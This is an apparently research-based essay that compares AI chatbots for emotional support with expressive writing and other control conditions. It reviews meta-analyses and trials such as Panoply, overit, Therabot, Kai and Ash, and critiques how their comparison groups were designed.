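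Compared with a waitlist, writing about the trauma (expressive writing) reduced PTSD symptoms by 0.43 standard deviations, and writing about something unimportant (neutral writing) reduced them by 0.37. Expressive writing would therefore seem to work moderately well if it were compared only with a waitlist, but to do almost nothing if it were compared only with neutral writing, where the difference is 0.06 standard deviations.

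The 0.37 effect for neutral writing is unlikely to come from articulating the trauma, because those participants were supposed to write about something else. Expecting to improve could account for some of it, as could the routine of sitting down to a task. People on a waitlist may also do worse than they would have done outside the trial, for instance because they put off looking for other help. So comparing expressive writing with a waitlist does not isolate the effect of articulating the trauma. The estimates are also uncertain. Gerger and colleagues found an elevated risk of bias in every study and inconsistency within the network, and the confidence intervals are wide, at 0.21 to 0.65 for expressive writing and 0.14 to 0.61 for neutral writing.

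A smaller set of studies on cancer patients shows the same pattern. *The Effects of Expressive Writing Interventions for Patients With Cancer* (Oh and Kim, 2016) found that quality of life was 0.37 higher after expressive writing than after no writing in three studies. In the four studies that used neutral writing as the control, the difference was 0.04 and not significant.

*Returning home from a full-scale armed conflict* describes a trial by Sayer and colleagues with 1,292 people, in which service members wrote about their return to civilian life. Six months later, those who wrote had less anger, had fewer physical complaints and were more likely to have jobs than peers who did not write.

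People also may not have to write about their own problems to benefit. Baikie and Wilhelm cite an experiment in which participants wrote about traumas that had never happened to them, and their physical health improved too. If that result is reliable, some of the benefit of expressive writing comes from working through strong emotions or building a story rather than from describing one's own situation.

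If a chatbot for trauma survivors outperformed a waitlist with an effect size of 0.4, it would only match the effect Gerger and colleagues found for writing on a neutral topic.

Their review also included enhanced writing, in which participants have extra contact with a therapist or get assignments tailored to them. It beat the waitlist by 0.81, nearly twice as much as ordinary expressive writing did. The larger effect might come from getting a response from someone else, but the enhanced-writing groups also had milder symptoms than the waitlist groups to begin with. When Gerger and colleagues removed the trials that compared the two directly, enhanced writing was no longer better than ordinary expressive writing.

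### Longer sessions and firmer instructions

Moderators are features of a study or its participants that go with larger or smaller effects. According to Reinhold and colleagues, Frattaroli found larger effects in studies with more sessions, longer sessions and more directive instructions. The effect did not depend on the spacing of the sessions, whether the topic was positive or negative, or whether the instructions were general or specific in focus.

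Lee and colleagues found the same for the amount of writing. The average effect was 0.27 in studies with one to four sessions and 0.60 in studies with nine or more. It was 0.35 for sessions longer than 15 minutes and 0.10 for shorter ones. Structured writing, in which the instructions guide what people write in each session, had an effect of 0.39, about twice that of free writing. All these figures are probably too high, because they are in line with the overall average before it was corrected for publication bias.

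Other reviews do not fully agree. Reinhold and colleagues found that each extra session added only 0.03 to the effect size, and that writing on a specific topic added about 0.1. Neither Smyth nor Guo found a relationship between the number of sessions and the size of the effect. Smyth found larger effects when the sessions were spread over a longer period, while Guo found larger effects when they were one to three days apart.

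Such contradictions are common with moderators because studies are not randomly assigned to be long or short. A team that runs nine sessions may also recruit more committed participants or use different questionnaires. More writing may well help more, but these comparisons cannot establish that it does.

The finding on instructions is particularly relevant to AI because a chatbot that asks what happened, then how it felt, then what might explain it gives people much the same guidance as a structured writing exercise. The chatbot could help more than unguided writing because of that structure alone.

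Privacy may matter as well. The standard instructions include a promise that all the writing will be confidential, but a user who does not trust the company behind a chatbot may hold back.

### Feeling worse before feeling better

People usually feel worse just after writing about a distressing event. Baikie and Wilhelm describe an immediate rise in distress, negative mood and physical symptoms. Smyth put the rise in distress at d = 0.84, larger than any of the later benefits in that review. Studies in which people became more upset did not have larger benefits later, so the distress is not a sign that the writing is working.

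In several studies in the chronic pain review, negative feelings increased after writing but typically subsided by three to four months.

This seems to conflict with the small immediate reduction in depressive symptoms that Reinhold and colleagues found. One reason may be that depression questionnaires usually ask about the past week or two, while mood scales ask how people feel right then. Reinhold and colleagues also suggest that writing may become less upsetting over several sessions, though they cite many studies in which it did not.

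The timing of the questionnaire could therefore decide the result of a chatbot trial. For example, two groups might start with an average distress of 5.0 on the 10-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2. One group writes alone about something painful, and its distress rises by 0.84 standard deviations, to about 6.7. The other group writes about similar matters to a chatbot, whose soothing replies keep distress at 5.0. Ten minutes after the session, the chatbot has an advantage of d = 0.84, although neither group feels better on average than at the start. A month later, both groups might average 4.5.

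Sparing people an unpleasant evening is a real benefit, but it is not the same as helping them recover. Researchers can't distinguish the two in a trial that stops after ten minutes.

A trial with a control group that does nothing could also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a chatbot is harmful. If the chatbot's questions lead people to write about painful events, they may feel worse than the control group at first. This effect is probably smaller for everyday problems, such as an argument about New Year, because they are less painful to write about than the traumas in these studies.

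### Expressive writing as a control condition

Researchers have given two different reasons for using expressive writing as a control. Reinhold and colleagues found that brief expressive writing had no lasting effect on depressive symptoms, so they suggest it could serve as a control in trials of treatments for those symptoms. *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* describes a trial that used online expressive writing as its control even though the researchers expected it to help. They wanted both groups to put negative thoughts into words on similar websites, so that the comparison would account for any benefit of doing so.

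The second reason fits chatbot trials better, because writing has some effect even without a chatbot. But on average, expressive writing helps only slightly more than neutral writing, so if a chatbot helped much more than neutral writing, the usual effect of an emotional topic could not explain most of the difference.

These averages don't apply to a control group that types a short note about a problem, because they come mostly from people who wrote about deeply emotional matters for about an hour in total, over several days. In the Korean studies, even sessions of up to 15 minutes had an average effect of only 0.10.

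There is some evidence that very short writing sessions can help. The Human Givens Institute describes an experiment in which undergraduates spent two minutes writing about something traumatic, positive or neutral. Those who wrote about something traumatic or positive rated their physical health higher than the neutral group did, up to six weeks later. The shortest positive writing intervention in the 2025 review consisted of two two-minute sessions.

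But one experiment that measured self-rated physical health is weak evidence about whether a one-minute note relieves distress. A trial that gives one group half an hour with a chatbot and the other a minute to jot down the problem does not compare the chatbot with expressive writing.

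## What a reply adds: experiments with listeners

To test whether a listener's response matters, psychologists ran several experiments in which everyone talked or wrote about something upsetting and the responses varied. Sympathy made people feel closer to the listener, but suggesting a different way of looking at the event did more to reduce their distress days later. Most of the listeners were human, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

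### A therapist compared with a blank page

Murray, Lamnin and Carver compared expressive writing with brief psychotherapy in *Emotional Expression in Written Essays and Psychotherapy* (1989). Some college students wrote about stressful events, some had therapy, and a control group wrote about trivial events. Writing about stressful events upset students for a while and led them to reinterpret the events to some extent, but did not change how they felt about them. Therapy upset students less, led to much more reinterpretation, and made their feelings much more positive.

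A therapist therefore seems to add a great deal to disclosure. But the comparison can't show which part of therapy helped, because a therapist asks questions, sympathises and suggests interpretations in the same conversation. Students may also expect more from a therapist than from writing. Later experiments controlled the listener's behaviour more tightly.

### Talking about an upsetting film

People's own troubles differ, and most people have already talked about them with someone. Some researchers avoid both problems by showing everyone the same upsetting film. They show it again two days later, when someone who has recovered from the first viewing should find it easier to watch.

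Lepore and colleagues (2000), in *Talking facilitates cognitive-emotional processes of adaptation to an acute stressor*, used this method with 256 undergraduates. After the first viewing, one group did not talk about the film. The others talked about it alone, to a listener who validated their reactions, or to a listener who invalidated them. Students who talked alone or to the validating listener had fewer intrusive thoughts over the next two days than those who did not talk, and they found the second viewing less stressful. The benefit was weaker for students who talked to the invalidating listener.

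In 2004, Lepore's team tested a challenging listener, who offered a more hopeful perspective on the film. Nils and Rimé (2012) report in *Beyond the Myth of Venting* that only the students who talked to this listener recovered better than those who did not talk. Talking with no listener or to a validating one had modest benefits at best. The results of the two experiments differ on how much talking with no listener helps, but neither gives much reason to think that a validating listener helps more.

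Nils and Rimé then ran their own experiment, which separated comfort from reframing. The 89 participants watched a nine-and-a-half-minute video about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then discussed it for five to ten minutes with a psychology student they knew well, usually a close friend. The psychology students all asked the same questions, such as which part was most shocking, so participants in every group had to put their reactions into words.

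About half of the friends offered sympathy and understanding, and the rest stayed emotionally neutral. Within each half, some friends also put the video in a more positive light, while others gave no opinion. The positive points came from a script in which the friend could say, for example, that such footage had already contributed to tougher laws on sex tourism and the closure of the cattle markets in the film, or that people also develop vaccines and fight poverty.

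Immediately after the conversation, participants rated how much the video had upset them on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.17 with reframing and 7.10 without it. Comfort had the opposite effect, with averages of 7.01 for participants with sympathetic friends and 6.23 for those with neutral ones. But participants with sympathetic friends felt closer to them and less lonely.

Two days later, after the second viewing, sympathy no longer had a detectable effect on distress, closeness or loneliness, but the effect of reframing remained. Participants also rated how much the conversation had benefited them.

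| Friend's response | How upsetting the video was two days later (1–10) | Felt benefit of the conversation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort and reframing | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Comfort only | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 7.02 | 3.70 |

Averaged over the comfort conditions, reframing reduced the distress rating from 7.08 to 5.70. This is an effect size (d) of about 0.6, several times the average effect of expressive writing. With only about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 1.05.

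In Nils and Rimé's experiment, sympathy temporarily made people more upset than a neutral reception did. They conclude that simply verbalising an emotion makes it worse for a while, but the experiment cannot show this because everyone in it talked. A neutral reception from a close friend is also an odd baseline, since most people would be taken aback if a friend stayed detached while they described a concentration camp. Some of the gap in closeness may come from the coldness of the neutral friends.

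Participants also learned from the reframing that the cattle markets had closed, which would probably make the footage easier to watch again whatever they thought of human nature. A chatbot has no comparable facts about most private quarrels, so when it suggests that the woman's partner felt outnumbered, it is guessing and may be wrong.

### Feeling helped without recovering

*Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) describes a survey in which 89% of 1,024 people agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief. *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?* (Zech and Rimé, 2005) tested this belief with events from people's own lives.

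In the first of two experiments, participants talked to an interviewer for 20 minutes about the most upsetting event of their lives, concentrating on either their feelings or the facts. A control group talked about something trivial. In the second experiment, 278 psychology students interviewed two volunteers each. Some volunteers talked for half an hour about a recent event that still troubled them. Others talked about a different upsetting event or a trivial topic, or did not talk at all.

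The events became less upsetting over time in every group. People who talked about their emotions did not recover faster at any follow-up, whether after three days, a week or two months. Yet they reported more benefit from the session than the controls did. In the second experiment, they rated it as more useful, more relieving and more helpful in putting themselves in order.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that students recovered better after talking about a film. One possible reason is that people tend to discuss an upsetting event with friends or family soon after it happens, often on the same day. Talking for another half-hour with Zech and Rimé's interviewers may therefore have added little, whereas the students had not talked about the film before the experiment began.

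Nils and Rimé suggest that people confuse the relief of having someone listen with recovery from the event. Their experiment offers some support, since participants with sympathetic friends rated the conversation as more beneficial even though they recovered no better. But the difference in ratings was only 0.55 points on a seven-point scale and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. People's belief that talking helps could also have raised their ratings, through an expectancy effect.

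The same gap appears in psychological debriefing, a group session held soon after a potentially traumatic event, in which participants describe what happened, what they thought and what the worst part was. According to Zech and colleagues, a review of six randomised trials found that debriefing had better results than no debriefing in two trials, made no difference in two and had some worse results in the other two. A 2002 meta-analysis concluded that a common form of debriefing did not reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and might even be harmful. In several other studies, the vast majority of participants had called debriefing useful.

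If a researcher asks only whether a conversation helped, people who recovered faster because of it will give much the same answer as people who did not.

### Panoply: replies from a trained crowd

The closest precursor to a chatbot trial with a writing-only control is a test of Panoply, a website on which people help one another to reappraise stressful situations. Morris, Schueller and Picard described it in *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* in 2015. Users described a stressful situation in one or two sentences and added the negative thoughts it provoked, with a limit of 500 characters per post. Replies typically came within about nine minutes, from fellow users and paid online workers who had all completed a training module of three to five minutes.

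Users got three kinds of reply. Some offered sympathy. Others identified distortions in the user's thinking, called "bugs", and the site suggested how to correct them. The third kind offered a more positive way of seeing the situation, but users had to write their own reappraisal before they could read it. Users could also take the training and reply to other people's posts.

The control group described their situations and thoughts in the same way on a matching website, but they got no replies and could not reply to others. Morris and colleagues asked each group to use its site for at least 25 minutes a week for three weeks. They analysed results from the 166 people, aged 18 to 35, who opened an account and completed the final questionnaires, 84 of them in the Panoply group.

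| Outcome | Panoply, before and after | Writing only, before and after | Difference at the end, adjusted for starting scores (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (lower is better) | 19.4 → 15.8 | 18.6 → 16.3 | −1.0 (−3.5 to 1.4) |
| Repetitive negative thinking (lower is better) | 46.8 → 42.4 | 48.2 → 44.2 | −0.8 (−3.7 to 2.1) |
| Use of reappraisal (higher is better) | 26.0 → 28.9 | 26.7 → 27.3 | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

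Depressive symptoms fell by 3.6 points in the Panoply group and 2.2 in the writing-only group. The adjusted difference of one point is only about 0.1 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations.

Of the three outcomes, only reappraisal clearly differed. It was also the skill the site taught, and participants reported it on a questionnaire. They may have begun to reappraise more often, or three weeks on the site may have taught them to recognise the questionnaire's descriptions as things they do.

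Panoply's advantage over writing was 5.5 points larger among the 91 participants whose depression scores were above the usual clinical cut-off than among the rest. Since the overall difference was one point, this implies that Panoply did roughly 3.5 points better than writing for the more depressed participants and 2 points worse for the others. Replies may therefore be most useful to people who are stuck in negative interpretations. Panoply had a similar advantage among participants who seldom used reappraisal at the start, which fits this explanation. Subgroups this small often give misleading results, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the finding.

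Even a clear advantage for Panoply would not have shown that the replies helped, because its users also learned to spot distorted thinking, practised on other people's problems and wrote their own reappraisals. These activities could have improved their skills even if nobody had answered their posts. Answering strangers might also make people feel useful.

Panoply users also spent much more time on their site, averaging 21 sessions and about 195 minutes in total, while the control group averaged ten sessions and about 32 minutes, less than half the time the researchers had asked for. Panoply users wrote more than twice as many words (1,013 compared with 434) but posted fewer descriptions of their own situations (2.7 compared with 6.6). Much of their extra writing was therefore about other people's problems, and matching the groups on word count would not have corrected that difference.

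Morris and colleagues also found that depression fell more in people whose use of reappraisal increased, and they suggested that reappraisal explained Panoply's benefits. But the study did not randomly assign reappraisal, and people may find it easier to see a situation in a better light when they are already less depressed.

Two more groups would have separated the effect of feedback from the effect of training. One would have received replies but no training and no chance to help others. The other would have done the training and practised on other people's posts, but received no replies to its own.

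### Who people think is listening

In 2018, Ho, Hancock and Miner tested whether confiding in a supposed chatbot has the same effects as confiding in a person. According to Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, they randomly assigned participants to talk about their feelings about a concern or to have a more factual conversation. The effects of emotional disclosure were equivalent whether participants thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. This suggests that people can benefit from confiding in something they think is a machine. The study does not show that a listener is necessary, because every participant had one.

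In *Digital Confessions* (2024), Croes and colleagues reached a similar result on what people are willing to reveal. Their experiment with 286 people compared a human with a chatbot, and low empathy with high empathy. Participants described their disclosures as equally intimate in the human and chatbot conditions. They feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. Of the factors studied, only a feeling of anonymity was directly linked to more intimate disclosure, and a private notebook can offer that feeling too.

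Neither result rules out an effect of the label. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested the label's effect while keeping the partner's words the same. German students and an unseen partner took turns answering eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship. Real students had written some of the partner's answers before the experiment, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written the others as fictional students. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers.

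Participants who thought they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner than those who thought it was human (an average of 3.72 versus 4.17 on a nine-point scale). They also wrote about 8% less (an average of 182 words versus 198). The share of words about themselves, their emotions and other people hardly differed, which fits the finding in *Digital Confessions* that disclosure was equally intimate. So the label seems to have changed how much people wrote more than how personal their writing was.

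This makes the effect of a reply harder to isolate, because the label changed the participants' own writing even though the replies were identical. People who wrote more also felt closer to their partner, though feeling closer may have led them to write more. Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness, not distress, and the partner's answers did not respond to what the participant had written. They therefore tested the label's effect in an exchange of confidences, which is quite different from help with a problem.

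The partner's answers also affected how close participants felt. When participants thought all the partners were human, they felt closer after personal conversations with the AI than after those with real students (4.48 versus 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants used slightly more of these words in return. So a partner can elicit disclosures by making its own, even without asking a question.

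People's preferences also affect how they judge a reply. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of preference. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the other. The AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

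Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated the conversation much higher than those who got a human, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI did not rate the conversation significantly higher for empathy or enjoyment, but they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the different ratings probably reflect the people more than the replies. People who choose an AI may also differ in many ways from people who don't, so we can't conclude from these ratings that getting one's choice makes a reply better.

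Uneven exclusions are also a problem. Shi and colleagues excluded conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, and human listeners are more likely than an AI to be slow. In total, exclusions removed about 11% of the people who talked to an AI but roughly 22% of those who talked to a human. If the missing human conversations were mostly poor ones, the AI's true advantage was larger than the published one.

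After these five-minute conversations, 70% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. But the studies of human conversation found that people can prefer a listener who does not help them recover.

### Comfort, reframing and the outcomes they affect

The strongest evidence that replies add something to disclosure is for reframing, which reduces later distress. This evidence comes mainly from two laboratory experiments with films, along with the older comparison between therapy and writing. The Panoply study applied reframing to people's own problems and found no clear overall advantage over writing in depressive symptoms, perhaps because any benefit was limited to people who were already depressed. The evidence that comfort helps is mostly about closeness, loneliness and how people rate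 the conversation, and the effects on closeness and loneliness were gone within two days.

A listener may be able to help someone reframe an experience without supplying an interpretation. *When chatting about negative experiences helps—and when it hurts* compared two kinds of prompt in online conversations about upsetting experiences. One encouraged participants to look at the experience from a broader perspective, and the other asked them to recount its upsetting details. Participants encouraged to take a broader perspective felt less negative and felt more closure. They also used "you" more often to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want".

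In these conversations, participants did the reframing themselves after a prompt, so a chatbot that only asks questions might help as much as one that offers interpretations. An AI that keeps asking for more painful detail might help less than one that asks how a quarrel will look in a year.

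## Studies with no writing comparison

Most evaluations of chatbots for emotional support either have no comparison group or compare users with people who did not write about their problems. These studies can show that people improved, and some can show that offering a chatbot helped, but they cannot show whether the chatbot's replies were necessary.

### A chatbot for breakups

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested overit, a chatbot that tries to change the beliefs that keep people distressed after a relationship ends. They recruited 254 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to the chatbot. The other 133 only filled in questionnaires, including one about the app. The breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, and nearly a third of the participants were already in a new relationship.

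People in the chatbot group had one conversation, typically about 20 minutes long. The app uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions in each of four phases. The chatbot begins by asking open-ended questions about what happened and how the person feels. It then looks for a limiting belief, such as "I'll never find love again", and goes through the evidence for and against it. In the third phase, it asks "what if" questions and explores other explanations of events. Finally, it asks what the person has learned.

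Both groups initially averaged about 35 or 36 points on a questionnaire about breakup distress. The table shows the average drop from that starting score.

| | Chatbot | Questionnaires only | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 | 0.70 |
| About one month | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 | 0.26 |

People who only filled in questionnaires also felt better, improving 40% as much as the chatbot group after a week and 74% as much after a month. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. Feeling better a few weeks sooner would still be worth 20 minutes of someone's time. The one-month figures are less reliable, because the researchers had not originally planned that follow-up and sent it only to people who had completed all the tasks on the first day. About a third of participants had already dropped out by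 the one-week questionnaire.

Time passed equally for both groups, so it cannot easily explain the 5.55-point gap at one week. But the gap combines the effects of everything in the 20 minutes with the chatbot. Participants told the story of the breakup, answered questions that drew out more of it, read the chatbot's interpretations, and probably expected all this to help. Unlike the other group, they also saw their distress score converted into a "recovery score".

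If 20 minutes of writing with no reply would have reduced distress by 4.5 points more than questionnaires did, the replies added about one point. If writing alone would have reduced it by only half a point more, the replies added about five. The trial's results would be the same in both cases.

Research on writing alone does little to show how much of the chatbot's advantage came from writing. The d of 0.70 is the gap divided by the standard deviation of people's changes in distress, about 8 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of starting scores, about 11 points, gives a d of about 0.5. In Gerger and colleagues' review of trauma survivors, expressive writing beat a waitlist by 0.43, so writing might account for most of the chatbot's advantage. But Reinhold and colleagues' review, which mostly covered trials with neutral writing as the control, found that expressive writing had practically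 no lasting effect on depressive symptoms.

Menzel and colleagues also asked participants whether they had had a sudden insight. The chatbot raised the share who said yes by 44 percentage points, and in a statistical model these insights accounted for about a third of its effect. The insights were not randomly assigned, so people who were already recovering may have been more likely to have them. Even if the estimate is right, an insight can come from the chatbot or from the participant's own writing. One participant wrote that the chatbot "related the loneliness to the wall that I had put up", which sounds like an interpretation the chatbot supplied. Another realised that "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship", which could have come from telling the story.

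The chatbot appeared to help men more than women. Men's distress fell by 14.7 points with the chatbot and 3.3 without it, compared with 7.4 and 3.8 for women. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the app may suit people who have few other opportunities to talk about their feelings. If so, much of the benefit for men might come from putting their feelings into words. However, only 21 men in the chatbot group completed the one-week questionnaire, and the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data.

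The researchers who tested the breakup chatbot overit acknowledge that their trial cannot separate the effect of its method from the effects of disclosure, time spent reflecting, expectancy or simply having a responsive conversation. They recommend comparing overit with a supportive chatbot and with one that encourages reflection without challenging people's beliefs, which would test whether challenging beliefs helps. Because everyone in those comparisons would still get replies, a trial would also need a group that writes about the breakup for 20 minutes and gets no answer.

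### Longer trials with waitlists

Other trials have lasted weeks instead of minutes, which gives users much more time to write. One tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use it for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

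Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) highlighted an average 51% fall in symptoms among people with depression who used the chatbot, Therabot. That figure includes any improvement they would have made anyway, though Therabot users did improve more than the waitlist group. According to a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, users spent an average of over six hours with the chatbot and sent about 260 messages. That time is more than five times the total writing time in a typical expressive writing trial, although users spent some of it reading replies. The summary recommends that future research include an active control.

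Flourish is a well-being app with an AI chatbot called Sunnie. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to the app or a waitlist for six weeks. By the end, app users had more positive feelings than the waitlist group (d = 0.33). They were also slightly less lonely, slightly more resilient and had a slightly stronger sense of belonging, but they showed no advantage in depression, anxiety or stress.

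Writing is part of the app's treatment, since Sunnie recommends activities such as journaling and listing three good things. The app also has mood check-ins, badges and weekly reports. Cachia and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out effects of general engagement, such as feeling supported. They point out that many users described improvements in their own words, and that 22% credited the chatbot. But users cannot know how they would have felt if they had kept a journal without the chatbot. Several of the researchers have a stake in the company that makes the app.

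The trial of Kai, another AI chatbot, added a second comparison group. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to Kai, group therapy or a waitlist for 12 weeks. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to HCPLive.

| Average score (lower is better) | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
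|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, before and after | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
| Depression, before and after | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |

Kai's advantage over the waitlist on anxiety was about two points, and more than half of that was because the waitlist group got worse. The term may have been stressful and Kai may have helped its users through it, or waiting may itself have been discouraging. Group therapy did not help with anxiety, so Kai had the same advantage over both groups. On depression, Kai's advantage was 1.91 points over the waitlist but only 0.65 over group therapy, so it was about two thirds smaller when the other group also got help.

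Group therapy is a hard comparison to beat, but it does not isolate the AI's contribution. Group members share the time, so each probably says less about their own problems than someone alone with a chatbot. Kai users wrote an average of 1,643 words a week, while Panoply users wrote about 1,000 words in three weeks.

Lonely students wrote about twice as much to Kai as students who were not lonely, and their anxiety improved more. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent more messages tended to improve more, and they suggest that lonely students benefited because they used Kai more. But each message was both the student's own writing and a request for a reply, so the number of messages cannot be used to separate the effect of writing from the effect of Kai's replies. Students who were feeling better may also have been more willing to keep using Kai.

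### Do active controls shrink the effect?

If much of a chatbot's benefit comes from writing, attention or the expectation of improving, its advantage should usually be smaller over a control group doing something helpful than over one on a waiting list. Two recent meta-analyses allow a rough check. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 trials of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (2025) covered 15 studies but had enough data to compare types of control group only for rule-based chatbots, which choose their replies by fixed rules.

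| Review and outcome | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, depression | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gong and colleagues, anxiety | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Rule-based chatbots, depression | 0.29 | 0.24 (self-help reading) |
| Rule-based chatbots, anxiety | 0.09 | 0.21 (self-help reading) |

The expected pattern appears in only two of the four rows. Gong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the types of control for either outcome. The comparison of rule-based chatbots with self-help reading for depression is almost uninformative because its 95% confidence interval extends from a harm of 0.98 to a benefit of 1.45.

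This may not show that chatbots have a benefit of their own, because these reviews use the label "active" loosely. Gong and colleagues applied it to usual treatment as well as to other treatments, placebos and attention controls. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025), likewise counted routine care and continued school support as active. Someone in an active control group may therefore have carried on much as before, without writing about their problems. Researchers also choose their own controls, so trials with active controls may differ from other trials in their chatbots or participants.

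Zhang and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30 across 14 trials of generative AI chatbots, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.59. They excluded trials in which the comparison group also used a chatbot. That makes sense for estimating a chatbot's overall effect, but it leaves out comparisons that could show which part of a chatbot helps.

The average effects in other reviews vary with the outcome measured. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025) found an effect of 0.35 on distress in adolescents and young adults. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) found 0.40 for depression but only 0.03 for anxiety.

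*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports effects on depression of 0.44 in a trial against a self-help e-book, 0.98 in a trial against a waitlist and 1.53 in a study with no control group. This pattern would be expected if weaker controls make a treatment look more effective, but the studies tested different products on different people, so the controls may not be the reason.

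Research on psychological treatment gives better evidence that waitlist comparisons enlarge effects. In Gerger and colleagues' review, expressive writing was clearly better than a waitlist but barely better than neutral writing.

Not every review supports this so clearly. *The efficacy of psychological interventions for anxiety in Parkinson's disease* found an average effect of 0.53 against inactive controls and 0.22 against active ones, but only two trials had active controls, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Among the trials with inactive controls, effects were smaller against waitlists (0.35) than against usual care or monitoring (0.67). So waitlists probably inflate effects in many trials, but there is no standard amount to subtract to correct for this.

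### What a waitlist trial can answer

Defenders of waitlist trials can reply that it doesn't matter which part of a chatbot works. A university deciding whether to give its students an app wants to know whether they will be better off with it than without it. That difference is the app's total effect, which should include the benefit of any writing the app gets students to do.

The Flourish trial suits this purpose quite well. Students on the waitlist kept their usual access to campus support, and the researchers analysed everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it. Users opened the app on about 3.5 days a week, although the researchers had asked for only two, and many students would probably not open a notebook that often.

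But a waitlist trial cannot show whether a weekly email with a few questions to write about would work as well. And if being on a waitlist makes people put off looking for other help, the trial overstates the benefit even for the university's original question.

### Improvement with no comparison group

Some studies follow only people who use a chatbot. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where Hull and Zhang work. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by d = 0.93 and anxiety by d = 0.79. Here d measures change within one group, so it is not comparable with the 0.70 from the breakup trial, which measures a difference between groups.

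Participants needed a score of at least 10 on a depression or anxiety questionnaire to enter the study, so regression to the mean would have lowered the average score even if Ash had no effect. The researchers also included only people who completed at least one later questionnaire, which leaves out anyone who quit right away.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a control group limits their claims, but they argue that the improvement was larger than past research would predict without treatment. They cite, for example, an average improvement of 16% in the control groups of therapy trials and a placebo effect of 0.28 for digital treatments. These benchmarks make it less likely that Ash had no effect, but they come from other people in other circumstances. In the breakup trial, the group that only filled in questionnaires improved by 0.6 standard deviations of its starting scores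 within about a month. In a study without a control group, researchers would have credited that improvement to whatever those people were using.

Even knowing exactly how untreated people fare would not separate the effect of Ash's replies from the effect of its users' own writing. Users spent an average of nine hours with the chatbot. Among those who were gradually improving, depression fell more in the weeks when they exchanged more words with it, but this measure has the same problem as counting messages to Kai.

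Companies can study far more people by analysing their records of conversations. In June 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for support or advice. Users' language tended to become more positive as the conversations went on. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the conversations do not usually drive people into despair, but it does not show that Claude's replies made anyone feel better.

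Conversations about problems tend to become more positive because they start with the problem. The woman who quarrelled with her partner has to describe the quarrel, so her first message is full of anger and hurt. Her last might be "Thanks, I'll try that tomorrow". Software that rates tone would record a large improvement, even if she had only run out of complaints and was being polite.

If her mood did improve, her own writing could be responsible. People's language can also change when nobody replies, as it did among the people who benefited from expressive writing in the research Smyth and colleagues described. To find out what Claude's replies add, researchers would need to know how the tone of similar people's writing changes over the same period without replies.

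The records also don't show how a user reacted to the chatbot's last reply, for example when someone reads a hurtful answer and closes the window. Someone who feels calmer at the end of a chat may be just as upset the next morning, and the company will not find out unless it asks.

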